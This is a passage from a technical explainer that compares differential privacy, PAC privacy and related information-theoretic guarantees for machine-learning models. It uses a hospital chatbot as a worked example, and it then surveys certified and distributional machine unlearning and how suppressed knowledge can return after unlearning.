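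For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite 72.3% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy for a model trained from scratch with DP at ε = 1. DP also lets the model's owner publish the weights. To get a publishable model from the private service, they had it label 210,000 photographs from another collection, kept the 40% whose labels the noise was unlikely to have changed, and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It learned about the secret subset only through those labels, so membership accuracy stays below 50.49% however often people query it.

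This requires training 128 models instead of one, each on half the data, and computing 128 predictions for every answer. The hospital would have to fine-tune its billion-parameter model 128 times.

### Generated text, databases and wasted noise

All the tasks in the table are classification, where each answer is a single label, but when a model writes text, every token counts as an answer. A budget that covers a million labels covers only 2,000 dialogues of 500 tokens, and the hospital's chatbot would have to run all 128 models for every token. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies PAC privacy to text generation and sets the noise according to how much the models in an ensemble disagree. *PACZero* (2026) applies PAC privacy to the fine-tuning of language models, using sign quantization, which keeps only the sign of a number.

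PAC privacy suits databases because a query's answer is often a single count or average. An early system, PAC-DB, ran each query on 128 random halves of the customers. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets 64 such results in one pass through the data. It converts each customer's identifier into a random-looking string of 64 bits, and each bit determines whether the customer belongs to the corresponding half. The whole query takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. The system rejects queries that would directly return protected data about individual customers.

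Battiston and colleagues state that a total budget of 1/128 nat limits membership accuracy to 53%, but the theorem gives 56%. Their system can also draw new halves for every query, giving each query a separate budget. Zhu and colleagues avoid redrawing because repeated draws eventually include everyone. After ten draws, 99.9% of customers have been in at least one half, so an observer can guess that a given customer's data was used at some point without looking at the answers.

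PAC privacy can add more Gaussian noise than its budget requires when results do not follow a bell curve. A result with only two possible values cannot leak more than 0.69 nats, yet the Gaussian bound grows without limit as the noise shrinks. In *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) proved that the gap between the stated budget and the actual leakage equals the KL divergence between the true distribution of the noisy result and a Gaussian with the same average and covariance. They also showed that raising the stated budget can reduce the actual leakage, so two procedures with equal budgets may leak different amounts. The gap is small when the noise is large compared with the variation in the results, as it is at very low budgets.

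Zhang and Vorobeychik's alternative, **Residual-PAC privacy**, measures the uncertainty that remains, H(X|M(X)), instead of the information leaked. When H(X) is finite, the two quantities add up to H(X), so the new definition alone adds no protection. The benefit comes from how they choose the noise. One program adds noise, a second learns to reconstruct the data from the noisy result, and the first adjusts the noise until the second is left with the required uncertainty. In their experiments, this gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness than the Gaussian method. The guarantee depends on the second program being close to the best possible, because poor reconstruction makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is.

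### What the observer already knows

The theorem compares the observer's success with that of someone who already knows D. Xiao and Devadas defend this as a cautious choice. If someone who knows that all the pictures in a pool show cats cannot tell which ones the owner used, someone who thinks they might show dogs will find it even harder. They acknowledge that the framework cannot measure how much harder, because its bounds depend only on the randomness of the data.

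That argument holds for guesses about which pictures the owner used, but PAC privacy does not protect the fact that they show cats. Xiao and Devadas note that if a result depends only on D, the whole dataset has perfect secrecy. If a clinic treats only women and publishes that fact, a stranger's chance of correctly guessing a patient's sex rises from 50% to 100%. Under PAC privacy, this is no gain, because an observer who knows D was already certain.

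In experiments like those of Zhu and colleagues, the observer knows even more, since D is a random choice among subsets of a known pool. The guarantee concerns which records the owner used. It doesn't directly protect what the records contain, so a patient's 40-bit number counts as known from the start. It also doesn't protect the make-up of the pool. If 55% of the hospital's 15,000 patients are women, nearly all of 128 random halves will contain between 54% and 56% women. If the 128 models have learned this, they will all answer yes when asked whether most patients are women, and the service will publish the answer without noise. The queries that incur no privacy loss are exactly those that models trained on different parts of the pool all answer the same way.

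The bound also assumes that the observer knows nothing about the secret subset apart from the answers. Because there are only 128 possible subsets, someone who has the list of them and knows whether ten particular patients are in the secret one can usually identify it without making any queries. Xiao and Devadas give a version of the theorem for such observers, in which both the mutual information and the prior chance of success must account for the extra knowledge. The hospital could make this attack harder by keeping the list secret.

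### Uncertainty about the source

PAC privacy can cover facts about the source if D includes uncertainty about them. Xiao and Devadas place no restriction on D, so it can first choose a source P at random and then draw the records from it, as a metadistribution does. With Y as the published result, the earlier split of the total information becomes

I(S;Y) = I(P;Y) + I(S;Y|P).

Standard uses of PAC privacy hold P fixed and bound only the second term. If P is random, the same procedure bounds the whole sum by B. Neither term can be negative, so I(P;Y) is also at most B, and the theorem then limits how well an observer can guess any fact about the source.

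The noise has to grow because the variance of a result across datasets is now the average variance within each source plus the variance between the sources' averages. Suppose the hospital publishes the share of women among its 15,000 dialogues, with a budget of 0.01 nats. The next table compares the noise for a known source with the noise for a source that is equally likely to contain 50% or 55% women. The two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how often the best possible observer can tell the two sources apart.

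| What D assumes about the source | Variation in the share | Noise | Accuracy of telling 50% from 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.4 | 2.9 | 80% |
| 50% or 55%, equally likely | 2.5 | 17.9 | 56% |

The theorem guarantees that no observer's accuracy can exceed 57% in the second case. The same budget sets no such limit in the first case, so the accuracy of 80% there does not violate the guarantee.

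More data reduces the required noise only when the source is known. With 1.5 million dialogues, the noise for a known source would fall to 0.3 points, because the share would hardly vary between samples. The noise for the uncertain source would still be 17.7 points, because it must hide the difference between the two possible answers, which would remain five points apart.

The protection also depends on which sources the hospital includes. Noise of 17.9 points hides the difference between 50% and 55%, but an observer deciding between 20% and 80% would still be right about 95% of the time. If the hospital treated every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it would need noise of about 204 points, which would make the published figure useless.

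For a model that answers queries, the accuracy lost to noise depends on the question. The hospital could train 64 models on data with 50% women and 64 on data with 55%, much as an attacker trains shadow models, and set the noise by how much the answers of all 128 differ. Questions about treatment for a broken wrist would probably get the same answer from both groups and need little noise. Questions whose answers depend on the share of women would need so much noise that the service would lose most of its accuracy on them.

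## How do the bounds compare on one model?

At the settings compared here, the strongest bound depends on which of the hospital's three secrets is being protected. Differential privacy (DP) protects the patient's 40-bit number far better than the other bounds do. PAC privacy sets the lowest limit on membership inference and is the only one that can hide the share of women, provided the hospital treats that share as uncertain.

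The comparison assumes that each of the 15,000 dialogues comes from a different patient and that only one of them contains the number. The observer assigns equal probability to the patient's dialogue being in the training set or not, and to the share of women being 50% or 55%. The DP guarantee has ε = 1 and δ = 0 for adding or removing one dialogue. The PAC guarantee has a total budget of 2⁻¹⁰ nats, or about 0.001. The table gives the highest chance of a correct guess that each bound allows.

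| Bound | Is the patient's dialogue included? | 40-bit number | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 16 billion bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One answer of 500 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 100% | 1 in a million | 100% |
| DP, ε = 1 | 73.1% | 2.5 in a trillion | over 99.9% |
| PAC privacy, share treated as known | 52.2% | 5.8 in 100,000 | 100% |
| PAC privacy, share treated as uncertain | 52.2% | 5.8 in 100,000 | 52.2% |

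### The working

The three secrets together need only 42 bits. The weights can hold 16 billion bits and a 500-token answer can carry 8,300, so neither limit rules out the model revealing all three. Twenty yes-or-no answers raise the chance of guessing the number from 2⁻⁴⁰ to at most 2⁻²⁰, but a single such answer could reveal either of the other two secrets.

Under DP, the limit for inclusion is e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the limit for the number is e × 2⁻⁴⁰. The share is different because it depends on many records. Changing a typical sample from 50% women to 55% means replacing 750 of the 15,000 dialogues. If ε is defined for replacing one dialogue, the probability of a result can change by a factor of about e^(750ε). To limit the observer to 73.1% accuracy on the share, ε must therefore be about 1/750, or half that under the add-or-remove definition. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is more than a thousand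 times larger.

For PAC privacy, the limit p comes from the inequality

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ 2⁻¹⁰.

When p₀ is 1/2, the left side is close to 2(p − ½)², which gives p = 52.2%, as Zhu and colleagues also report for this budget. When p₀ is 2⁻⁴⁰, the left side is close to p(ln(p/p₀) − 1), which gives p = 0.000058. These limits require a prior under which both the patient's inclusion and the number are random.

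The last column depends on whether the prior fixes the share. If it does, the hospital can publish, without adding noise, whether more than 52.5% of its patients are women, because the answer is practically constant. If the prior allows both shares, the same answer carries nearly 0.69 nats, and the hospital must randomize it until nobody can guess the correct share more than 52.2% of the time. Publishing the percentage itself within this budget would require noise with a standard deviation of about 57 percentage points.

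### Why the ranking changes between inclusion and the number

PAC privacy's limit for inclusion is lower because its budget is stricter. With ε = 0.088, DP would also limit inclusion to 52.2%, and it would limit the number to 1.09 × 2⁻⁴⁰. A PAC budget of 0.11 nats gives the same 73.1% limit for inclusion as ε = 1, but allows about a 0.5% chance of guessing the number. Matching the two guarantees on inclusion therefore widens the gap for the number.

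The gap exists because DP limits how much more likely any result can become, while mutual information limits an average of logarithms. Under DP with δ = 0, the chance of guessing a secret in one record can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, however small it was. Under a mutual information bound, the information needed to reveal a secret grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Raising the chance of a correct guess from one in two to certainty takes 0.69 nats, and raising it from one in a trillion to certainty takes 27.6 nats, only about 40 times as much.

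The hospital could therefore reveal the number in 3.5 out of 100,000 training runs, reveal nothing in the others, and use exactly 2⁻¹⁰ nats. The limit in the table is higher, at 5.8, because a procedure can also publish a wrong number in all the other runs. The observer then can't tell when the number is right, so publishing the right number equally often uses fewer nats.

Zhu and colleagues, like Zhang and Vorobeychik, compare PAC privacy with DP by setting both to the same limit on membership inference. This comparison is fair for membership, but it doesn't measure the protection of rare secrets, which is much weaker.

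### A small average and one exposed patient

Zhang and Vorobeychik analyse "name and shame", a procedure that publishes a record in full with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. The mutual information between the record and the output is that probability times the record's entropy. If a patient's dialogue contains 1,000 bits (693 nats) that an outsider could not infer, the hospital could publish the whole dialogue in one run out of 710,000 and stay within the budget of 2⁻¹⁰ nats.

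The prior can make this much worse. In experiments on random subsets of a known pool, the records' contents count as known, and only their inclusion is secret. Publishing the dialogue then reveals at most 0.69 nats, so the same limit on information allows it in one run out of 710.

DP with δ = 0 rules out the procedure, because a result that is impossible without the patient's record must also be impossible with it. But developers usually train language models using methods with a positive δ, which allows each record to appear with probability δ. If δ is 10⁻⁵, the general limit for the number rises from 2.5 in a trillion to about 1 in 100,000, only six times lower than the PAC limit.

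The observer's actual chance of guessing the number depends on how the procedure fails. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) distinguishes catastrophic failure, in which some results disclose a record with certainty, from graceful failure, in which some doubt always remains. Bell-curve noise fails gracefully, and if a single release with it has ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the observer's chance of guessing the number is at most about 6 in a trillion. Name and shame, which fails catastrophically, can satisfy the same two parameters and reveal the number over a million times as often.

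Catastrophic failures can also be accidental. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* describes a method for publishing a median or other quantile that picks at random from the values in the dataset, favouring those near the true answer, so every published figure is a real person's value. Choosing from a fixed grid of values avoids the problem. Publishing a random sample of records has a similar flaw. As *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains, an observer deciding between two possible versions of one record either learns nothing from the sample or learns which version is correct.

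### Which guarantee implies which

*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) defines a version of DP that limits the mutual information between the output and any one record, given all the others. The limit must hold for every distribution of the data, so it describes the procedure alone. Cuff and Yu proved that this guarantee is weaker than DP with δ = 0 and at least as strong as DP with δ above zero. The next table combines their results with the limits from earlier sections, with ε defined for replacing one record.

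| Guarantee | What it implies | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or outputs of at most k bits | PAC privacy with a total budget of 0.69k nats | None |
| DP with ε, δ = 0 | At most ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) nats about any record, given the others | None |
| DP with ε, δ = 0 | PAC privacy with a total budget of nε²/2 nats | Independent records (otherwise n²ε²/2) |
| At most b nats about any record, given the others | DP with ε = 0 and δ = √(2b) | The limit holds for every data distribution |
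| DP with δ above zero | Some limit on the nats about each record | Finitely many possible records or outputs |
| PAC privacy for one data distribution | No DP guarantee in general | |

At ε = 1, the bound in the second row is 0.46 nats per record. The bound in the third row is 7,500 nats for the hospital's whole dataset, so DP is a poor way to meet a small PAC budget. Guaranteeing at most 2⁻¹⁰ nats in total would require an ε of about 0.0004, even with independent records.

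In the fourth row, a limit of 2⁻¹⁰ nats per record gives δ = 0.044, which again limits membership inference to 52.2%. But a guarantee of δ = 0.044 alone would also allow a procedure that publishes 4.4% of the records, so converting one guarantee into another can lose most of the protection.

PAC privacy does not imply DP because its budget limits leakage only on average over the stated distribution of datasets. A procedure may reveal nothing on datasets that are likely under that distribution and still publish a patient's record on a dataset that the distribution excludes.

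Cuff and Yu also found that their definition, unlike DP, does not automatically protect groups. Suppose two patients have the same 40-bit number in their records. A procedure usually publishes nothing, but with a small probability q it publishes the number if the records match and reports a mismatch if they do not. An observer who knows one patient's number can learn only whether the other's is the same, which amounts to at most 0.69q nats. An observer who knows only that the numbers match can learn the number itself, which amounts to 27.7q nats. With δ = 0, a DP guarantee of ε for one record implies a guarantee of 2ε for the pair.

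### Trust, accumulation and outside checks

The guarantees also place different demands on the hospital and on anyone who wants to verify its claims.

| | What is random | Who must be trusted | How losses add up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Nothing has to be | Nobody, if the file is public | File sizes add | The size of the file |
| Output limits | Nothing has to be | The operator, to enforce the limit and keep the weights secret | Bits add, including across customers who cooperate | Only the answers they receive |
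| DP | The training procedure | The trainer, to add the noise and keep it secret | ε adds at worst, and more slowly over many small steps | An audit can disprove a claimed ε but cannot prove it |
| PAC privacy | The data and the added noise | The owner, to draw the data as stated and keep the draw secret | Nats add if the noise allows for earlier answers | The noise calculation, if they have the data pool |

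Adding up budgets can overstate the noise that several releases need. Xiao and Devadas computed two sets of averages from a random half of 100 patient records, one for age and weight and one for blood pressure. When they calibrated the noise separately, with half a nat for each set, its combined length was 7.32, compared with 4.57 when they calibrated it jointly for 1 nat.

Outside tests also have trouble detecting rare exposures. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines audits that make many guesses about a single training run. A version of name and shame that always publishes one record is not differentially private, yet it barely changes the result of such an audit. With 15,000 dialogues, an auditor who knew one answer for certain and guessed the rest at random would be right 50.003% of the time on average, instead of 50%. If the procedure publishes a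 record in only one run out of 710,000, an auditor who examines one run will almost certainly not see a published record.

An outsider can't confirm from a model's outputs that a PAC prior is realistic. Training on a random half of a fixed pool of records partly solves this, because the owner creates the randomness instead of assuming it. But the guarantee then covers only which records the owner chose from the pool.

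### The case for each approach

Capacity and output limits need almost no assumptions. They hold for any training method and any data, and they apply to existing models. An output limit can also protect a long secret without retraining, as the example of the twenty yes-or-no answers shows. On the hospital's model, though, an output limit that protects the number allows very little ordinary use.

Supporters of DP stress that its guarantee does not depend on the data or on what the observer knows. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) shows the risk of releasing exact figures with the example of a company that reports an average salary of $500,000 for 25 employees, then $505,000 after hiring a 26th. Together, the two averages reveal that the new employee earns $630,000. DP noise would blur the difference between them and limit the combined privacy loss. Cuff and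 Yu add that DP suits the decision an individual faces, because a patient can withhold their own record but cannot control what other people's records reveal about them.

*Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) argues that DP also lets an owner publish the full method without weakening the protection, so users can account for the noise in their analyses. PAC privacy shares much of this advantage, because its theorem assumes that the observer knows the procedure and the data distribution.

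Supporters of PAC privacy point out that DP requires a proof of how much any possible record could change the result, and that such proofs are often infeasible for complicated procedures. PAC privacy needs only simulation and adds less noise when the procedure is stable on realistic data. Zhu and colleagues compared their service with a DP version in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. Both were set to limit membership inference success to 73.1% across all queries. As the number of queries grew, the DP version's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, while the PAC version stayed accurate.

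DP does better when public data are available. Zhu and colleagues cite 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model pretrained on public images and then fine-tuned with ε = 1. Their own publishable model reached 91.86%, although with a much stricter limit on membership inference.

They also argue that PAC privacy handles groups better, because DP's ε grows with the size of the group. Whether it does depends on how the group's members are included in the training set. Suppose ten members of a family are either all in or all out, with equal probability. If both guarantees limit the chance of correctly guessing whether one person was included to 52.2%, the PAC limit for the family is still 52.2%, provided the prior treats them as a unit, while the DP limit rises to 71%. But if each of the ten is included independently, the limit on the chance of guessing all ten correctly is 0.15% under DP and 0.27%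 under the PAC theorem.

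## What can a claim of unlearning guarantee?

The guarantees compared so far have to be in place before anyone uses the model, but requests to remove something usually arrive later. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both former users' data and the models built from it. Machine unlearning tries to meet such requests by changing a trained model instead of training a new one. Some methods provably give nearly the same result as training without the deleted records, but that does not show that the model has lost any particular piece of knowledge.

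When one of the hospital's patients withdraws consent, the hospital could make three different claims about its updated model:

- It matches a model trained without the patient's dialogue.
- It no longer holds a certain fact, such as the patient's 40-bit number or the share of women, so nobody could recover that fact even from the weights.
- It no longer states the fact when people ask, which is behavioural suppression.

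The second claim implies the third, because a model that has lost a fact can state it only by luck. No other implication holds between the claims. For example, a model can match a model trained without the patient's dialogue and still state the patient's number, if the number appears in another dialogue.

### Certified unlearning

Sekhari and colleagues define certified unlearning by comparing two histories. In one, the hospital trains on a dataset S and then deletes a set of records U. In the other, it trains on S without U from the start and then runs the deletion procedure with an empty request. Let A be the training procedure, Ā the deletion procedure, and T(S) any extra statistics the hospital stores. For every set E of possible weights,

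Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ E] + δ,

and the same inequality must hold with the two histories exchanged.

This is the inequality of differential privacy (DP) applied to a different pair of cases, and several of its properties carry over. For example, the 73.1% limit on guessing membership at ε = 1 becomes a limit on guessing which history occurred. Huang and Canonne (2023) proved in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so the guarantee also covers every answer the model gives. They also showed that the ε values of successive requests add up in the simplest case, where the hospital stores only the model and leaves it unchanged if nobody asks for a deletion. Ten requests at ε = 0.1 each then give ε = 1.

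DP has to hide every record in advance, because nobody knows which patients will ask to have their records deleted. A deletion procedure runs after a patient asks, so it can undo the effect of that particular record. If the hospital publishes only the average age of its 15,000 patients, it can delete one patient by multiplying the average by 15,000, subtracting that patient's age and dividing by 14,999. The result is exactly the average of everyone else, so ε and δ are both zero without any noise.

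In return, certified unlearning gives narrower protection. It does nothing for patients who never request deletion, and it cannot undo any disclosure made before the deletion. It also assumes that the observer sees only the updated model. An observer who also had the old average could work out the deleted patient's age, as in the earlier salary example.

The direct way to reach ε = 0 for a neural network is to retrain it without the records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that needs less computation because it splits the data. If the hospital trains ten models on separate tenths of its dialogues and combines their answers, each deletion requires retraining only one of them.

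### How many records a model can lose

A procedure that returns the same useless model after every request satisfies the definition, so researchers also measure accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues define the **deletion capacity** as the largest number of records that people can delete, even if they choose the most damaging ones, while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible.

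Every unlearning method is limited, because deletion can make the remaining data misleading. If half of 15,000 patients are women and 1,500 women ask for their data to be deleted, the share of women in the data falls from 50% to 44% (6,000 of 13,500).

Sekhari and colleagues studied convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no misleading local minima. Ignoring constants and logarithms, methods that rely on DP alone can delete about n/√d of n records from a model with d parameters. A method that also uses the deleted records and some stored statistics can delete about n/d^(1/4). With 15,000 records and 10,000 parameters, those figures are 150 and 1,500. Huang and Canonne showed that the capacity of the DP-based methods is nεα/√(d log(1/δ)) up to a constant factor, where α is the tolerated excess loss.

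*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) reported a capacity of order n√α, which does not fall as the model grows. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found a mistake in that analysis, but their corrected bound still implies a capacity of this order. They also determined how accurate any certified method can be when the loss is smooth and curves upwards at least a minimum amount in every direction. Apart from a factor that depends on how uneven the curvature is, the smallest possible excess loss after m deletions is of order

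**1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)).**

The first term is the ordinary error from having only n records, and the second is the error added by unlearning. Retraining from scratch adds (m/n)², so no certified method can do much better unless ε is at least comparable with the number of parameters. With 98 parameters and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.98. At ε = 100 it falls to 0.14, but such a guarantee lets an observer's odds change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The algorithm that achieves it usually returns a solution computed with the deleted records still included. A positive δ does not help, and the limits hold even if the hospital keeps its whole dataset.

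The hospital's second term is smaller than the first if 100 patients ask for deletion, but 150 times as large as the first if 1,500 ask. At any meaningful ε, then, a certified method cannot be much more accurate than retraining, so it is worth using only if it saves computation. Language models do not meet the theory's conditions on the loss, so the formula does not apply to the hospital's actual model.

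### A certified method for neural networks

Earlier proofs for networks required a smooth loss, and most required a known limit on how sharply it can curve. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, dropped both requirements. The main version of their method works as follows:

1. Scale the original weights down, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀.
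2. Compute a gradient on the remaining records only, and scale it down to a length of at most C₁.
3. Move the weights against the gradient by a step of size γ, and add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been T updates, then continue training without noise.

This gives (ε, δ)-unlearning if

σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / ε²T) (C₀ + C₁γT)².

The noise must mask the difference between two runs of the method, one starting from the original model and the other from a model that never saw the deleted records. The starting models are at most 2C₀ apart, and each update can push them at most 2C₁γ further apart. More steps can therefore increase the distance, but they also allow noise to be added more times. The required noise is smallest at T = C₀/(C₁γ) steps.

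This argument applies whichever records the hospital deletes, and however many. The noise has to make any two starting models hard to tell apart, so it must destroy nearly everything specific to the original model, including what it learned from the records the hospital keeps. In one run with 20,000 weights and ε = 1, the noise at each step had a typical length of 35, while the original weights had a length of at most 20. Each step also halved the weights, so after 30 steps the original weights' contribution had shrunk to less than a billionth of its initial size. The model lost almost all its accuracy, then recovered faster than a freshly initialised model improved. Koloskova and colleagues suggest that useful information survived, but a better-scaled starting point could also explain the faster recovery.

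They tested the method by deleting a random 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes over the data and 50% after 23, while retraining took 18 and 30 passes. They also tried a larger network pretrained on public images, with only three new layers trained on CIFAR-100. It reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A model with group-level DP never exceeded 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even at ε = 50.

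Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that models with very many parameters are a problem for their method. With the same σ, the noise added to the hospital's billion weights would have a length of about 7,900.

### What the hospital has to keep

Koloskova and colleagues' method needs the remaining records, which the hospital may have discarded to protect its patients. In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use a substitute dataset instead. They estimate the curvature of the loss around the trained weights from this dataset, then correct the weights in one step and add noise that increases with the total variation distance between the substitute and original distributions. The proof requires a strongly convex loss and the exact distance. In practice the hospital would have to estimate that distance, which weakens the guarantee.

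The model and the records to forget are sometimes not enough to work out what the model should be after deletion. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) points out that different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, patients aged 40, 50 and 60 have a median age of 50, and so do patients aged 20, 50 and 90. After the 50-year-old leaves, the median should be 50 in the first group and 55 in the second, but the old median and the deleted age are the same in both. Radić and colleagues proved lower bounds on how much a training method must memorise to allow arbitrary deletions using only the model and the deleted records. A model built for easy deletion may therefore hold more information about its records until the deletion happens.

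Other work sets a weaker goal. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes a definition that protects only against attackers who can see what the system has stored, so a system that stores less has less to protect. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) aims to correct the bias that bad records introduced. For squared-error loss, its method achieves the best possible accuracy using the model, the unwanted records and a small sample of the rest. The loss of accuracy depends on the share of unwanted records and on how much they differ from the others. This method could help the hospital remove the effect of wrongly recorded diagnoses, but it would not support a claim that a patient's data had been removed, because the corrected weights may still depend on those data.

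### Deleting records without deleting knowledge

Even perfect retraining can leave a deleted record's contents in the model. Let R be the remaining records. For a deletion chosen without looking at the data, the retrained weights depend on U only through R, so

I(U;W|R) = 0, but I(U;W) can be as large as I(U;R).

If the patient's number appears in two dialogues and the hospital deletes one, the retrained model may still hold all 40 bits. Facts about the source are even harder to remove. Deleting half the dialogues at random, for example, would hardly change the share of women.

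Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, cite evidence that language models can reproduce passages word for word after developers have removed them from the training data, because other passages overlap with them. They therefore ask which records have to go to remove a whole domain. Let p₁ be the unwanted distribution, p₂ the one to preserve, and p the distribution of the edited data. They require

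KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε.

The first condition keeps the edited data far from the unwanted domain, and the second keeps them close to the rest. Here ε is a divergence, unrelated to the privacy parameter.

If the edited data follow p₂ exactly, ε is zero and α is KL(p₁‖p₂). Any larger α requires ε to be above zero. For normal distributions with the same variance, the smallest possible ε is then (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))². For example, if KL(p₁‖p₂) is 2 nats, raising α to 4.5 nats requires an ε of at least 0.5 nats.

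Edited data can be far from the unwanted distribution and still reveal information about it. In the same example, with a standard deviation of 1, the unwanted data could have an average of 0 and the wanted data an average of 2. Reaching 4.5 nats moves the average of the edited data to 3. Someone who knows that it should be 2 can tell from the overshoot that the unwanted data had a lower average.

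Even when the edited dataset is far from the unwanted domain, a model trained on it may still predict well there. Allouah and colleagues proved that the best predictor for the edited data has an excess loss on the unwanted domain of at least α − δ₁, where δ₁ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. Suppose the hospital removes dialogues about mental disorders from the training data of a model that predicts doctors' answers. This may mainly change which patient messages appear in the data. If general medical knowledge is enough to answer the missing messages, δ₁ can be as large as α, and the bound then does not guarantee any excess loss.

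Allouah and colleagues compared random deletion with selective deletion, which starts with the records that look least like the data to preserve. The table gives the share of unwanted records each method had to delete to reach a target. For simulated data, the target was half the divergence that full deletion would achieve. For real data, the retrained model's recall or accuracy on the unwanted domain had to fall to half its original value.

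| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to the rest | 65% | 18% |
| Simulated, very different from the rest | 65% | 50% |
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

The filter for toxic comments caught profane ones almost as well as before until about 80% of them had been removed from its training data, presumably because it had learned much of what it needed from other toxic comments. Selective deletion helps most when the two domains are similar, as the theory for bell curves predicts. However, the targets in the table are only halfway points, and a model that recognises cats half as well as before still knows something about cats.

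### Penalizing information directly

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, add the leakage itself to the quantity that training minimizes:

(1 − λ) C(Y;S,Z) + λ I(S′;Z).

Z is what the model should forget, S is what the owner releases, and S′ is whatever an auditor examines. C is the penalty for performing badly on the task Y, and λ sets the balance between forgetting Z and performing well on Y.

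Z can be an attribute such as a patient's sex. Deleting the attribute from the data is often not enough, because other details reveal it. Xu and Strohmer give the example of a recruiting model that still favoured men after its developers removed explicit mentions of gender, partly because applications named all-women colleges. For deleting records, they use Z to indicate whether data come from the remaining records alone or from a mixture that includes the deleted ones. An auditor can check this definition with just the released model and the original dataset, while other definitions require comparison with a retrained model that nobody has.

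As with PAC privacy, if Z has two equally likely values, a leakage of 0.01 nats limits the accuracy of guessing it to 57%. The choice of Z determines what the guarantee protects. A chatbot whose answers do not depend on a patient's sex could still state that 55% of the patients are women. To hide that share, Z would have to indicate which of the two possible sources the hospital's data came from.

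The guarantee covers only S′, so if S′ consists of the model's outputs, a low I(S′;Z) does not limit what the weights contain. For example, a model could reply "I don't know" to every question about the share of women unless the prompt contains a particular 40-bit password. A million tests with random passwords would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The tested answers would almost certainly carry no information about the share, even though the weights contain it.

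### When suppressed knowledge returns

Ordinary unlearning methods can leave a similar gap between answers and weights. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the answers to 100 questions about little-known historical events from a 3-billion-parameter language model. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question. This stricter test raised measured recall by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking each question once.

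The models were then trained further, either on unrelated material or on related facts they were supposed to keep. The table shows the percentage of "forgotten" questions the models could answer. The original model could answer 76%.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After related training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
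| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, twice as many steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The unrelated material did not cover the forgotten events, so by the data processing inequality, the information in the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned weights. About half the facts were still recoverable after GradDiff, which had seemed to remove nearly everything.

JensUn, Singh and colleagues' method, trains the model to reply "No idea" to the chosen questions while keeping its other predictions close to the original ones. It measures both goals with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure related to KL divergence that changes the model gently at first. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not bring the answers back, whereas in earlier work they cite, lower precision recovered knowledge after unlearning with several other methods. A 2025 approach looks for weights whose behaviour is stable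 under small changes. It reduces the return of knowledge, but Singh and colleagues found cases in which the knowledge still came back.

JensUn did not always remove knowledge completely. When Singh and colleagues retrained a model on the unlearned answers for two of the five topics, it answered 5% of the questions on the other three correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In a separate test on facts about famous people, a model that had unlearned ten people still answered 6% of direct questions and 16% of fill-in-the-blank questions correctly. With twenty people, the figures were 17% and 20%. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

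A better attack might recover more from any of these models. Certified unlearning does not have this weakness, because neither rounding nor further training can undo it unless someone uses the deleted records again. But it guarantees only the deletion of records, so the model can still learn the same facts from other data.

### What an outsider can check

The hospital cannot prove that it deleted the dialogue by giving a regulator its updated weights. Thudi and colleagues point out that different datasets can produce the same weights, most obviously when two patients have identical records. Certified unlearning concerns how likely a procedure is to produce each possible result, and a single result cannot confirm those probabilities.

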